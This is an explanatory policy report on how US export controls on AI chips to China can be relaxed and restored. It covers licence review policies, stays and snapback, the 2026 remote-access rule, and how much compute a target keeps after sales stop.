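# Designing AI compute restrictions that can be relaxed or restored as diplomatic relations change

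## Background: AI chip controls and how sanctions are eased

Compute restrictions are government limits on another country's access to the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI). They cover exports of specialised chips and, in part, the rental of machines containing them. The United States has applied broad controls on AI chips to China since October 2022. It has since tightened them, extended them to more chips, and partly loosened them in 2025 and 2026. Chips have also come up in trade talks between the two governments. During negotiations in 2025, President Trump refused China one model, the B30A, according to the think-tank IFP's report *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

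The state that imposes a restriction (the sender) wants to be able to offer relief, meaning any loosening, temporary or permanent, when relations with the restricted state (the target) improve. It also wants to be able to restore the restriction. Governments have long experience easing and restoring economic sanctions but very little doing the same with AI chip controls, and the differences between the two affect almost every design choice.

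### Compute, and why governments can control it

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Training a large model means passing enormous amounts of data through it on thousands of chips at once, often for weeks. The chips do many simple calculations in parallel, mostly multiplication and addition. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a leading AI project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. Many developers own no chips and rent time in someone else's data centre.

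Governments can control AI chips mostly because the chips are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that anyone who wants to use an AI chip must either hold it or rent it from someone who does, and that the holder can shut others out, if only by unplugging the machine. Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold, because copying them costs almost nothing and the copies survive if the original is deleted. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed, and a large cluster draws so much power that it is hard to hide.

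Few companies can make leading-edge AI chips, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, fabricates nearly all of them. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, produces, and on fast memory that comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. By Epoch AI's count, the five biggest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips in total by late 2025, and Nvidia accounted for about half. A government can shape most of the world's supply if it has authority over these firms or influence with the governments that do. The United States uses both authority and influence, and its foreign direct product rule covers certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology.

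Chips still reach China despite the controls. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in chips with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Huawei lost access to TSMC under US controls, but it has its own chips made through a separate manufacturing chain and supplied about 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025. Smuggling and domestic supply both affect reversibility, because a target with other sources of chips has less to gain from relief and less to fear from losing it.

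### Licences, presumptions and the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and applies the chip rules. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises it to keep a list of controlled items, forbid unauthorised exports and require licences.

An export licence is official permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer. The exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which decides together with other agencies. The licence requirement determines which goods need permission and for which destinations. A separate review policy determines how officials treat applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they start with no presumption either way. Under a presumption of approval, they usually grant the licence. BIS's *Implementation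 of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for chips going to China and a group of other countries, and a presumption of approval for the same chips going to most other destinations that needed a licence.

A government can relax a restriction without repealing it by keeping the licence requirement and changing the review policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did this for one class of chips bound for China. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year once it stopped presuming refusal. *Part 750*, the procedural part of the export regulations, also allows the bureau to suspend or revoke a licence it has already issued.

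Other rules depend on the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes an Entity List of foreign companies, research institutions, public bodies and individuals. Exporters need a licence to supply them with the items specified in each entry, in addition to meeting the general requirements. Each entry also states the policy for reviewing licence applications. An entity can be listed if there is a reasonable belief that it takes part in activities against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS may remove an entity that has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume it.

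### Total processing performance

A rule about "advanced" chips needs a number. The US one is total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed weighted by the length of the numbers that the chip works with. The 2023 rule defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The 2 is there because manufacturers' datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together, and if it supports several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

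For the H100, the headline speed at 8 bits is 3,958 trillion operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in the data, and the US definition excludes it. Without sparsity the speed is half as high, as University of Tübingen's *H100* page notes: 1,979 trillion. The datasheet number already includes the factor of 2, so MacTOPS is 989.5, and

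TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832.

At 16 bits the chip's speed is lower, 989.4 trillion operations per second in the figures that Glenn K. Lockwood lists, but the calculation gives almost the same result: 989.4 × 16 = 15,830. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, and weighting by bit length keeps the same chip from looking twice as powerful whenever its maker quotes a shorter format.

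The 2023 rule put a chip in its strictest category if its TPP was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a high "performance density", meaning TPP divided by the area of the silicon. The H100's TPP is 3.3 times the first threshold and 9.9 times the second, which is presumably the basis for IFP's statement that the chip exceeds the thresholds by almost ten times. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and better memory. It falls below the ceiling of 21,000 that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review because the official definition of TPP excludes sparse speeds. If sparse speeds counted, both chips would score about 31,700.

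### Withholding a benefit and withholding a capability

The stated purpose of BIS's 2023 rule is to protect US national security by limiting China's access to computing power that would advance its military modernisation, weapons programmes and surveillance. The 2026 rule adds the aim of maintaining US technological superiority and leadership in AI. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, a critical essay based on the agency's documents, Paul Triolo identifies a further goal of shaping the world's technology supply chains in favour of trusted suppliers. Analysts dispute how much each of these goals should count.

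Sanctions and export controls can both block a company's shipments, but they have different purposes. A sanction withholds a benefit, such as oil revenue or the use of foreign banks, to change the target's behaviour. The sender hopes to lift it eventually, and much of its force comes from the prospect of relief. An export control is meant to keep a capability from the target, so it works for as long as the target lacks that capability, whether or not the target's government changes its behaviour.

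In practice, measures combine features of export controls and sanctions. The Entity List is an export control, but as with a sanction, its restrictions may be lifted if the conduct that prompted them stops. The general chip controls have no such provision. They depend on a chip's performance, its destination and, since 2026, assurances from the exporter and the customer. A target government cannot meet any of these conditions by, for example, signing an arms agreement. To use chip controls in bargaining, the government imposing them has to add conditions that the target government can meet.

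The design of a compute restriction also has to account for the bargain failing. If a sender lets a target export oil for a year and then withdraws permission, the target keeps the money it has earned, but the income stops. If the sender instead licenses 100,000 H100s during that year, the target still has all of them when the restriction returns and can keep running them. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across chip designs. On that median, a chip that reached the target on its release day would still be useful for frontier training for nearly three years after a restriction returned twelve months later, and for other work for years after that. IFP expects this period to shorten now that Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every year, which would reduce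 the problem but not remove it.

Conditions on how the target uses the chips are a weak substitute for getting them back. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, judge that the licence conditions for H200s will be hard to audit or enforce once the chips are in China. With rented compute, by contrast, cloud companies already meter each customer's use for billing and can in principle reduce or cut off access in real time. How reversible a restriction is therefore depends as much on whether the sender supplies chips or rented compute as on how the rule is worded.

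### Suspension, waiver, termination and snapback

Diplomats and lawyers have several words for easing a restriction, and they differ mostly in what it takes to bring the restriction back. Suppose a town council, after complaints about noise, passes a bylaw banning a café's tables from the pavement. The café promises to clear the tables by ten every night, and the council is willing to give it a chance.

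The council could suspend the bylaw, leaving the text on the books but not applying it until, say, 30 September. A US agency that suspends its own rule calls this a stay. BIS has suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on listed companies to firms they own, and China has suspended part of its licensing scheme for rare earths, as Triolo records. A suspension needs a default at expiry, meaning a rule for whether the tables stay out or the ban returns on 1 October if nobody has decided anything. The default determines which side benefits from delay.

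A waiver suits a different case, where a higher law requires the council to ban the tables but lets the mayor make exceptions. The mayor signs a waiver for three months, and must then sign another for the café to keep its tables. The café therefore faces uncertainty every quarter, and the mayor has a regular occasion to read the complaints.

Terminating a sanction means repealing the law that imposes it. If the conduct that prompted the sanction resumes, legislators have to debate and pass a new law, and they may face opposition from companies that do business with the target. Because the sanction is hard to restore, termination is the most valuable form of relief for the sanctioned country and the riskiest for the country that imposed it.

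With a snapback, the council suspends the bylaw, and both sides agree beforehand that the ban will return without a fresh vote if two complaints are upheld in a month. The best-known example is in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The event that starts the procedure, here the second upheld complaint, is called the trigger. Even an automatic procedure takes time. If a neighbour complains on Saturday, an inspector upholds the complaint on Wednesday and the café then has a week to clear the pavement, the whole process takes eleven days. The total time for detection, decision and wind-down is the restoration lag. The council would never negotiate over some things, such as a clear path for fire engines. In compute policy, the restrictions that stay in force however good relations become are called the safety floor.

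A compute restriction that a sender can relax and restore must be conditional, verifiable and reversible. Relief must depend on conduct that both governments have described in advance, precisely enough for the target to know what would end its access. The sender must be able to find out whether the target is keeping the conditions, and to show others that it has not invented a breach. The restriction must also be reversible in practice as well as in law, so restoring it must take away computing power the target still needs, soon enough to prevent the harm the restriction was meant to prevent.

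## The legal instruments that loosen and tighten chip controls

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the US government stopped sales of one AI chip to China, allowed them again, opened a route for sales of a much faster chip, and then restricted the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. It used a different legal instrument almost every time. Some of these instruments take effect on the day an official sends a letter, while others require a published rule. They also differ in what happens if the government takes no further action, which matters at least as much for a restriction meant to be relaxed and restored.

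US officials can usually restore a restriction quickly because the law sets few procedural requirements for any of these instruments. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and delay the start date. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export rules from these steps, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noted when it changed its policy on the H200. BIS filed that rule on the afternoon of 13 January 2026, and it took effect on 15 January. The Commerce Department cited the same Act to skip prior notice for a 132-page rule in November, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

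### Letters to single companies

BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single firm by notifying it. Trade lawyers call the notice an "is informed" letter, after the wording of the regulations, and it binds only the recipient. A senior BIS official may give the notice orally but must confirm it in writing within two working days. BIS does not have to publish the letter, so the public often learns of it from the company's statements to investors.

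The government used this instrument against the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370, spread over a large piece of silicon, which kept it outside the 2023 thresholds. But it has fast memory, which helps in running trained models. On 9 April 2025, officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China. Five days later, they said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter, mostly for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. A letter can include a grace period for goods already in transit, but BIS is not required to offer one.

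The reversal took about four months. Nvidia announced in July that the government had promised to grant licences, and BIS began issuing them in August. It did not need to withdraw the requirement to do this. Relief came as licences granted under it, so the government could bring back the stop by refusing the next application. (Few sales followed, partly because Beijing discouraged Chinese firms from buying.)

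BIS can also withdraw a letter outright. In late May 2025 it sent letters restricting sales to China by the main suppliers of chip-design software. On 2 July, after US-China trade talks, it rescinded them with immediate effect. BIS imposed and lifted the restrictions in less than six weeks without changing any regulation. This is about as reversible as a restriction gets for the country imposing it, but the target country can't easily rely on it because it may never see the text that governs its access.

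President Trump said in August 2025 that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from the licensed H20 sales, and that its rival AMD would do the same for its own licensed sales. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected to receive the money but that the government had published no regulation requiring it. The legal basis was doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for processing a licence application. The government could argue that the companies had agreed to pay, but the arrangement would then rest on little more than their consent. No public text set out when the payments would start or stop, or what would happen to them if the licences ended.

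### Changing how officials review applications

In January 2026 BIS loosened its controls through a published rule that moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. AMD lists the MI325X's 16-bit speed as about 1,307 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 20,900, so BIS presumably set the TPP limit just above that chip's.

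The exporter has to certify a good deal before the softer policy applies:

- Sales to China must not delay any US customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for US users.
- The total sent to China and Macau must stay within 50% of what the supplier has shipped to US customers. The regulation counts this in aggregate TPP for the same product, from its first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application.
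- A US laboratory with no stake in the deal must test a sample from each shipment, in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must list remote users in China and seven other places, including those whose parent company has its headquarters there.

An application without these certifications, or at least a commitment to supply them before export, goes back to the presumption of denial.

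The 50% cap keeps China's purchases of each chip model below those of US customers, but it does not limit the total computing power that China can accumulate. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could ask to send 500,000 to China, and that allowance would grow with every further US sale. A second qualifying chip would have its own allowance. The cap therefore does little to contain the damage if relations later worsen.

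The rule also has no expiry date, and none of its conditions concern the Chinese government's conduct, so the relief continues unless someone acts. To tighten controls again, BIS would have to publish another rule restoring the presumption of denial, which it could do within days. That rule would govern new applications, but licences already granted would stay valid until they expired or BIS revoked them, so goods in transit under a licence would normally arrive.

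The testing provisions give BIS one faster way to tighten controls. BIS may disqualify a testing laboratory at any time and for any reason, by letter to an exporter. Case-by-case review then stops for each exporter using that laboratory until the exporter tells BIS that it has chosen a new one. If only a few laboratories can do the work, BIS could slow the trade considerably without amending the rule. But an exporter can restart review by naming another qualified laboratory, so the provision works better as a pause than as a way of restoring the restriction.

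Testing in the United States also helped the government collect its share, which Trump put at 25% when he announced the H200 decision in December 2025. This time the share took the form of a tariff. A proclamation of 14 January 2026 imposed a 25% duty on a narrow class of advanced chips under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds. The H200 is made in Taiwan, but case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes denial for chips shipped to China from anywhere else. An H200 bound for China therefore has to enter the United States first, and the duty is due on entry.

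A tariff on imports avoids the ban on export taxes, at least in form, and unlike the 15% share it has a published text. But the US Treasury collects the duty only while the sales continue, so the government would lose revenue as well as its chipmakers' goodwill if it restored the restriction.

### Imposing a new licence requirement

The largest tightening of the period came on 19 November 2026, when an interim final rule took effect. Such a rule binds at once, and the agency takes comments afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the sender knows will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based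 in one of these countries. Officials review applications case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. With the H100's score of 15,832,

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758,

so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or $26 million worth of chips at the H100's release price. The limit catches much smaller operations than frontier training, and the rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media firms run.

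The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to work as a unified whole. Under that definition, a Chinese company renting 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites would seem to stay below the limit. The firm expects the threshold and the counting method to be key issues in the comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

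BIS took the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule narrows that position but does not fully abandon it. It requires a licence for the chips themselves, both when they first ship and when a data centre later switches them to a restricted use. For example, an operator in Malaysia that bought its chips for local customers would need a licence if it later started renting 800 H100s to a Chinese firm.

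Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that don't "face future export restrictions", so the immediate threat is to their supply of new chips. They can continue the existing service during those 90 days, so the legal part of the restoration lag may be three months even for rented compute, which a provider could cut off in minutes. A separate clause gives qualifying goods already en route only 30 days, subject to conditions.

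The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might divert them. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures ranging from import restrictions to a lower status in the US export control system. The rule is easy to extend because the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. To undo it, BIS would have to publish another rule, though it could give partial relief at any time by granting licences generously.

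How much compute China loses under the rule depends on those licensing decisions. IFP had forecast that overseas rentals would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). In early December 2026, the rule remained as published.

The press release for the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which also directed BIS to issue it. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The Treasury Secretary had complained that four agencies wanted to put Megaspeed,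 a Singapore cloud company, on a trade blacklist while the Commerce Department did not, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. (Megaspeed says it complies with export law.) If a target of chip controls negotiates relief with one part of the US government, another part may be able to withdraw it.

### Non-enforcement and licence revocation

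A government can also loosen a rule by announcing that it will not enforce it. The announcement requires no change to the regulations and takes effect as soon as exporters believe it. BIS did this in May 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, and promised a replacement. It did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026.

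According to Reuters, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies in those eighteen months. Firms also had trouble working out which parts of the old rule still applied, since some of its provisions had written earlier BIS guidance into law. Morrison Foerster describe a lack of clarity throughout the period and add that the November rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that had already served Chinese companies. A firm that relies on non-enforcement has only the agency's assurance that it is safe, and officials can withdraw that assurance as quickly as they gave it. Non-enforcement is probably the worst available form of relief to offer as a diplomatic concession, because the target country cannot count on it and the country imposing the controls cannot recover the chips it let through.

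Revoking a licence tightens controls. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke an export licence without notice, and the exporter must stop any shipments not yet sent. In May 2024 it revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei. A suspension is easier to reverse. In May 2025 the government suspended GE Aerospace's licences to supply engines for a Chinese airliner, and restored them in early July, around the time it withdrew the letters on chip-design software. Revocation lets officials choose the buyer and the product without changing the general policy, but it has an effect only if there are undelivered goods.

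### Stays with matching deadlines

Of these instruments, only the suspension of the Affiliates Rule had an end date from the start. BIS published the rule on 30 September 2025, extending the licence requirements for listed companies to firms they own at least half of. If a company on the Entity List owned 60% of a subsidiary, an American exporter now needed a licence to supply the subsidiary too. China protested, and after Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in South Korea, BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025.

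On 5 November 2026, four days before the one-year stay of the Affiliates Rule was due to end, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which moved the end date to 10 January 2027. If BIS does nothing by then, the rule will apply again. The extension makes no provision for goods in transit at that point, although BIS could add one.

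China had suspended several measures of its own under the truce, and in November 2026 it extended them for two months as well. The pauses cover different things:

- **Listed US firms.** In April 2025 China had banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to 16 US entities. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) gives the new period as two months from 10 November. Chinese exporters must still apply for a licence, and the ministry grants one if the application meets its requirements. In effect the suspension turns a ban into case-by-case review.
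- **Rare earths and batteries.** Six notices from 2025 remain suspended from 11 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, as Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists them. They cover five rare earths, superhard materials, and certain battery and graphite products and technology. Some also reach goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as US rules reach foreign-made chips.
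- **Gallium, germanium and antimony.** China banned exports of these to the United States in December 2024, in response to US chip controls. People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the suspension, due to end on 27 November 2026, now runs to 27 January 2027. It also covers superhard materials and stricter checks on graphite.

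China retained some leverage by leaving some of its export controls out of the truce. It has required export licences for seven other rare earths since April 2025, including the dysprosium and terbium used in high-performance magnets, and still does, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

With matched deadlines, neither government has to give up its restriction for good and then hope that the other will follow. Each knows the other could restore its measure, and both must decide at about the same time whether to extend their pauses. The deadlines also give officials a fixed reason to meet. If one side wants to retaliate, it can let its pause run out. The Straits Times notes that China could have answered the US chip rule this way, by letting the gallium suspension expire without announcing a new measure.

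China's decision on 24 November to extend the gallium pause is the best available evidence of how the arrangement works under strain. Eight days earlier, as Trump was travelling to Asia for talks with Xi, the United States announced its restrictions on rented compute. China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions violated the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures, but it still extended the pause. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University reads this as an effort to keep the AI dispute separate from the truce while retaining the option to escalate. Other explanations are possible, including Xi's wish for calm before a party congress in 2027, so one extension does not prove that matched deadlines have a stabilising effect.

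The episode exposes a gap in the design, because the truce paused only particular measures and the United States tightened controls through another. BIS's extension of the Affiliates stay does not mention China or any Chinese commitment, so under US law the pause is unconditional until it expires. China's ministry does link its pause on the 16 entities to the latest round of trade talks, but neither government has published a test for whether a new restriction breaks the bargain. China's pauses expire on 10 and 27 January, before the 90-day licence deadline of 17 February, so Beijing may have to choose between extending them and retaliating before it knows how strictly Washington will apply the November rule.

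A two-month extension is worth far less to companies than a sixth of a one-year extension. Suppose an exporter signs a contract in December for delivery in March to a subsidiary of a listed Chinese company. It needs no licence under the Affiliates Rule when it signs, but it may need one by March and may not get it. The exporter can delay the contract, write in a right to cancel, or find another customer, all of which cost money even if the stay is extended again. It also has to keep tracing who owns its customers, because the rule could return on 11 January. Chinese suppliers of rare earths and their US buyers have much the same problem. Any order that takes more than two months to fill will cross at least one deadline, so firms that can afford to will build up stocks or look for suppliers elsewhere.

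Those precautions weaken the bargaining tool. A buyer with a year's stock of gallium has less to fear from the end of a suspension, and so does a Chinese AI company that has stockpiled chips. Longer suspensions would give firms more reason to depend on continued relief, which would strengthen the sender's threat to withdraw it. But a restriction would return more slowly if the sender could restore it only by waiting for the suspension to expire. The sender can avoid that delay by pairing a long suspension with a separate procedure for ending it early after a breach. The 2025 and 2026 stays include no such procedure, although BIS could end its own early by publishing another rule.

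### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Speed | Durability | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to one company | Same day | Lasts until BIS acts; binds only the recipient | Very easy: a second letter, or licences granted under the first |
| Change of review policy | Days | No expiry date, but officials decide each application afresh | Easy for new applications; BIS must revoke existing licences separately |
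| New licence requirement | Days to impose; in November 2026, 30 days for qualifying goods en route and 90 for existing services | High: lasts until another rule repeals it | Moderate: full relief needs a new rule, partial relief only licences |
| Stay of a rule | Days | Fixed by its end date | Automatic: the restriction returns unless BIS extends the stay |
| Non-enforcement | Same day | Low: rests on an announcement | Easy on paper; chips already shipped stay where they are |
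| Licence suspension or revocation | Same day | Lasts until BIS restores the licence or grants a new one | Easy after a suspension; after revocation the exporter must apply again |

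## What can be taken back once computing power has been supplied

BIS can revoke an export licence in a day, but chips that have already arrived keep working. The effect of restoring a restriction therefore depends on what the sender supplied: time on someone else's computers, chips, chipmaking machines, or the results of using any of them.

### From rented time to trained models

The table runs from the easiest kind of supply to withdraw to the hardest.

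| What the target receives | Who holds it | What the sender can withdraw | What the target keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computing time | A cloud company | All further use | Results so far |
| Leased chips in a third country | A data-centre owner under another government | Further use, if the owner or that government cooperates | Results so far, and the chips if someone moves them |
| Chips sold outright | The target | New deliveries and technical support | The chips, for years |
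| Chipmaking equipment | The target's factories | New machines, spare parts and servicing | The machines and the chips they make |
| Trained models and know-how | Anyone with a copy or the skills | Almost nothing | Everything |

A customer that rents computing time runs its programs on the cloud company's hardware, so the company can stop the computing by closing the account. The customer keeps whatever it has downloaded, which can include a partly trained model. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training in case a machine fails. A firm that loses access partway through training can resume from its last downloaded checkpoint on other chips, though more slowly if it has fewer of them.

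A lease gives the customer whole machines, often for years, in a country such as Malaysia. The chips are in neither the target's territory nor the sender's, so the sender has to work through their owner. The US rule of November 2026 on rented compute does this through restrictions that stay with the chips. It binds even a holder who took no part in the original export, as Morrison Foerster point out, and it still applies after a foreign manufacturer has built the chips into its own servers. If an owner ignores the rule, US officials can prosecute it or cut off its future supplies, but they would need the local government's help to seize the machines. Someone may also move the chips into China, where they are as hard to recover as chips sold there.

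Chips sold outright run without the manufacturer's permission, unless a built-in lock enforces a licence. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek shows how long such purchases can matter. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, went from one chip to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, according to an interview with its founder cited in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The fund also spent about $180 million on two data centres, all before the controls of October 2022, which could not affect chips it already owned.

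Chipmaking equipment is worse for the sender to supply than chips, because it keeps adding to the target's stock. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the tools installed in China could process 45,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. The increase alone would allow 420,000 more wafers a year, though not all of them would become AI chips. The machines need spare parts and visits from the maker's engineers, which is a reason to rank equipment as easier to withdraw than chips. But a factory without this support tends to decline over months or years, and the target keeps every chip it makes in the meantime.

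A trained model is a file of numbers. One with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable disk. The supplying country may be able to stop its own companies from hosting the model, but it cannot recall the copies. It cannot take back know-how either. Engineers who have learned to keep 10,000 chips working on a single training run can use that skill on the next cluster, whoever made the chips.

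### What remains of 500,000 chips

For chips sold outright, the sender needs to know how much computing power the target still has at some date after sales stop. Call this C(t):

C(t) = Σ Nᵢ × Pᵢ × s(t − tᵢ)

Nᵢ is the number of chips in shipment i, Pᵢ is the performance of each chip, and s is the share still working at the shipment's age, t − tᵢ. The Σ means adding up all past shipments. Ending sales stops new terms from being added to the sum but leaves the existing ones, which shrink only as chips fail.

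The uncertain part is s. A December 2025 AFP article, carried by SpaceDaily, cites an annual failure rate of 9% from a Meta study of its Llama model. That figure counts faults that interrupted training, some of which technicians can repair, so the rate of permanent loss is probably lower. Critics in the same article, including the investor Michael Burry, expect AI chips to last only two or three years, while Nvidia defends the industry's usual four to six. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports a lower figure of one to three years from an unnamed Google architect, who added that chips last longer when run less intensively.

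Goedecke, a software engineer, is sceptical on his blog of the claimed three-year limit on chip life. He notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, a chip Nvidia began making in 2020. Google says it has eight-year-old chips of its own design running at full load. Goedecke also cites an anonymous commenter whose university cluster had lost less than 20% of its chips in six years. This is anecdotal, but hard to reconcile with a three-year limit.

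Part of the disagreement is about money. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that a working chip can still be worth retiring if a newer one would earn several times as much from the same electricity. That reasoning assumes the owner can buy the newer chip. Restored restrictions lengthen the useful life of chips already sold, because the target often can't buy newer ones and the old chips may well be its best use of the electricity. It will therefore run them for longer than an American company would.

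Suppose a sender allows 500,000 H200s in one year and then stops. That is about half of the total that the US policy of January 2026 would permit, on an estimate of just under a million that Tang and Tran cite. At 15,832 TPP each, the stock starts at 7.9 billion. With 9% failing each year, and counting from the last delivery as if all the chips were new that day, the number still working after two years is

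500,000 × 0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 414,000,

or 6.6 billion TPP. The target has kept 83% of what it bought.

Relative to the frontier, the same stock shrinks much faster. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and by 2030 the number could be in the millions, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. If "millions" means two million, the count grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year from 2023, and each chip is also faster than its predecessors. A yearly tripling of frontier needs is therefore a reasonable assumption, though no more than that. If the 500,000 chips were exactly what a frontier project needed on the day of delivery, two years later they would cover

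0.83 ÷ (3 × 3) ≈ 9%

of the need. The next table varies both assumptions. Its first row uses the university cluster's losses, about 3.7% a year, and its last row has chips wearing out evenly over three years.

| Losses | Chips working after two years | Share of frontier needs if they double yearly | If they triple | If they quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% a year | 464,000 | 23% | 10% | 6% |
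| 9% a year | 414,000 | 21% | 9% | 5% |
| All within three years | 167,000 | 8% | 4% | 2% |

The growth of frontier needs matters more than the failure rate, except in the most pessimistic case. Whether this should reassure the sender depends on the purpose of its restriction. If it wants to stay ahead, a target with 9% of what the frontier requires has fallen well behind, and the passage of time has largely restored the restriction. If it wants to keep the target from some fixed capability, such as a model good enough to help design a weapon, the relevant figure is 414,000 chips. A model the target could train on the day of the last delivery is one it can still train two years later, probably more easily, since developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation.

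### What a target can compute before access ends

Even when a sender can cut off access completely, the target goes on computing during the restoration lag. The amount is

operations = number of chips × speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it reaches in practice. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3.1 model, so 40% is realistic for a well-run cluster. Take 100,000 H200-class chips at their 16-bit speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second, and a lag of 90 days, the period the November rule gives existing data centres. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so

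100,000 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

The table compares this with four well-known training runs.

| Model | Operations used in training | How many such runs fit into the lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 94 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.6 |

The figure for Llama is Meta's own. The DeepSeek-V3 figure comes from a standard approximation of six operations per active parameter per unit of training text, applied to the 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion units that DeepSeek reported. The GPT-4 figure uses CSIS's count of 25,000 chips and assumes that they were A100s running for 90 days at 40% utilization. The figure for xAI's Grok 4 is an outside estimate. Leading developers now seldom publish such figures, and the largest training runs of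 2026 may well have used several times as much computing power.

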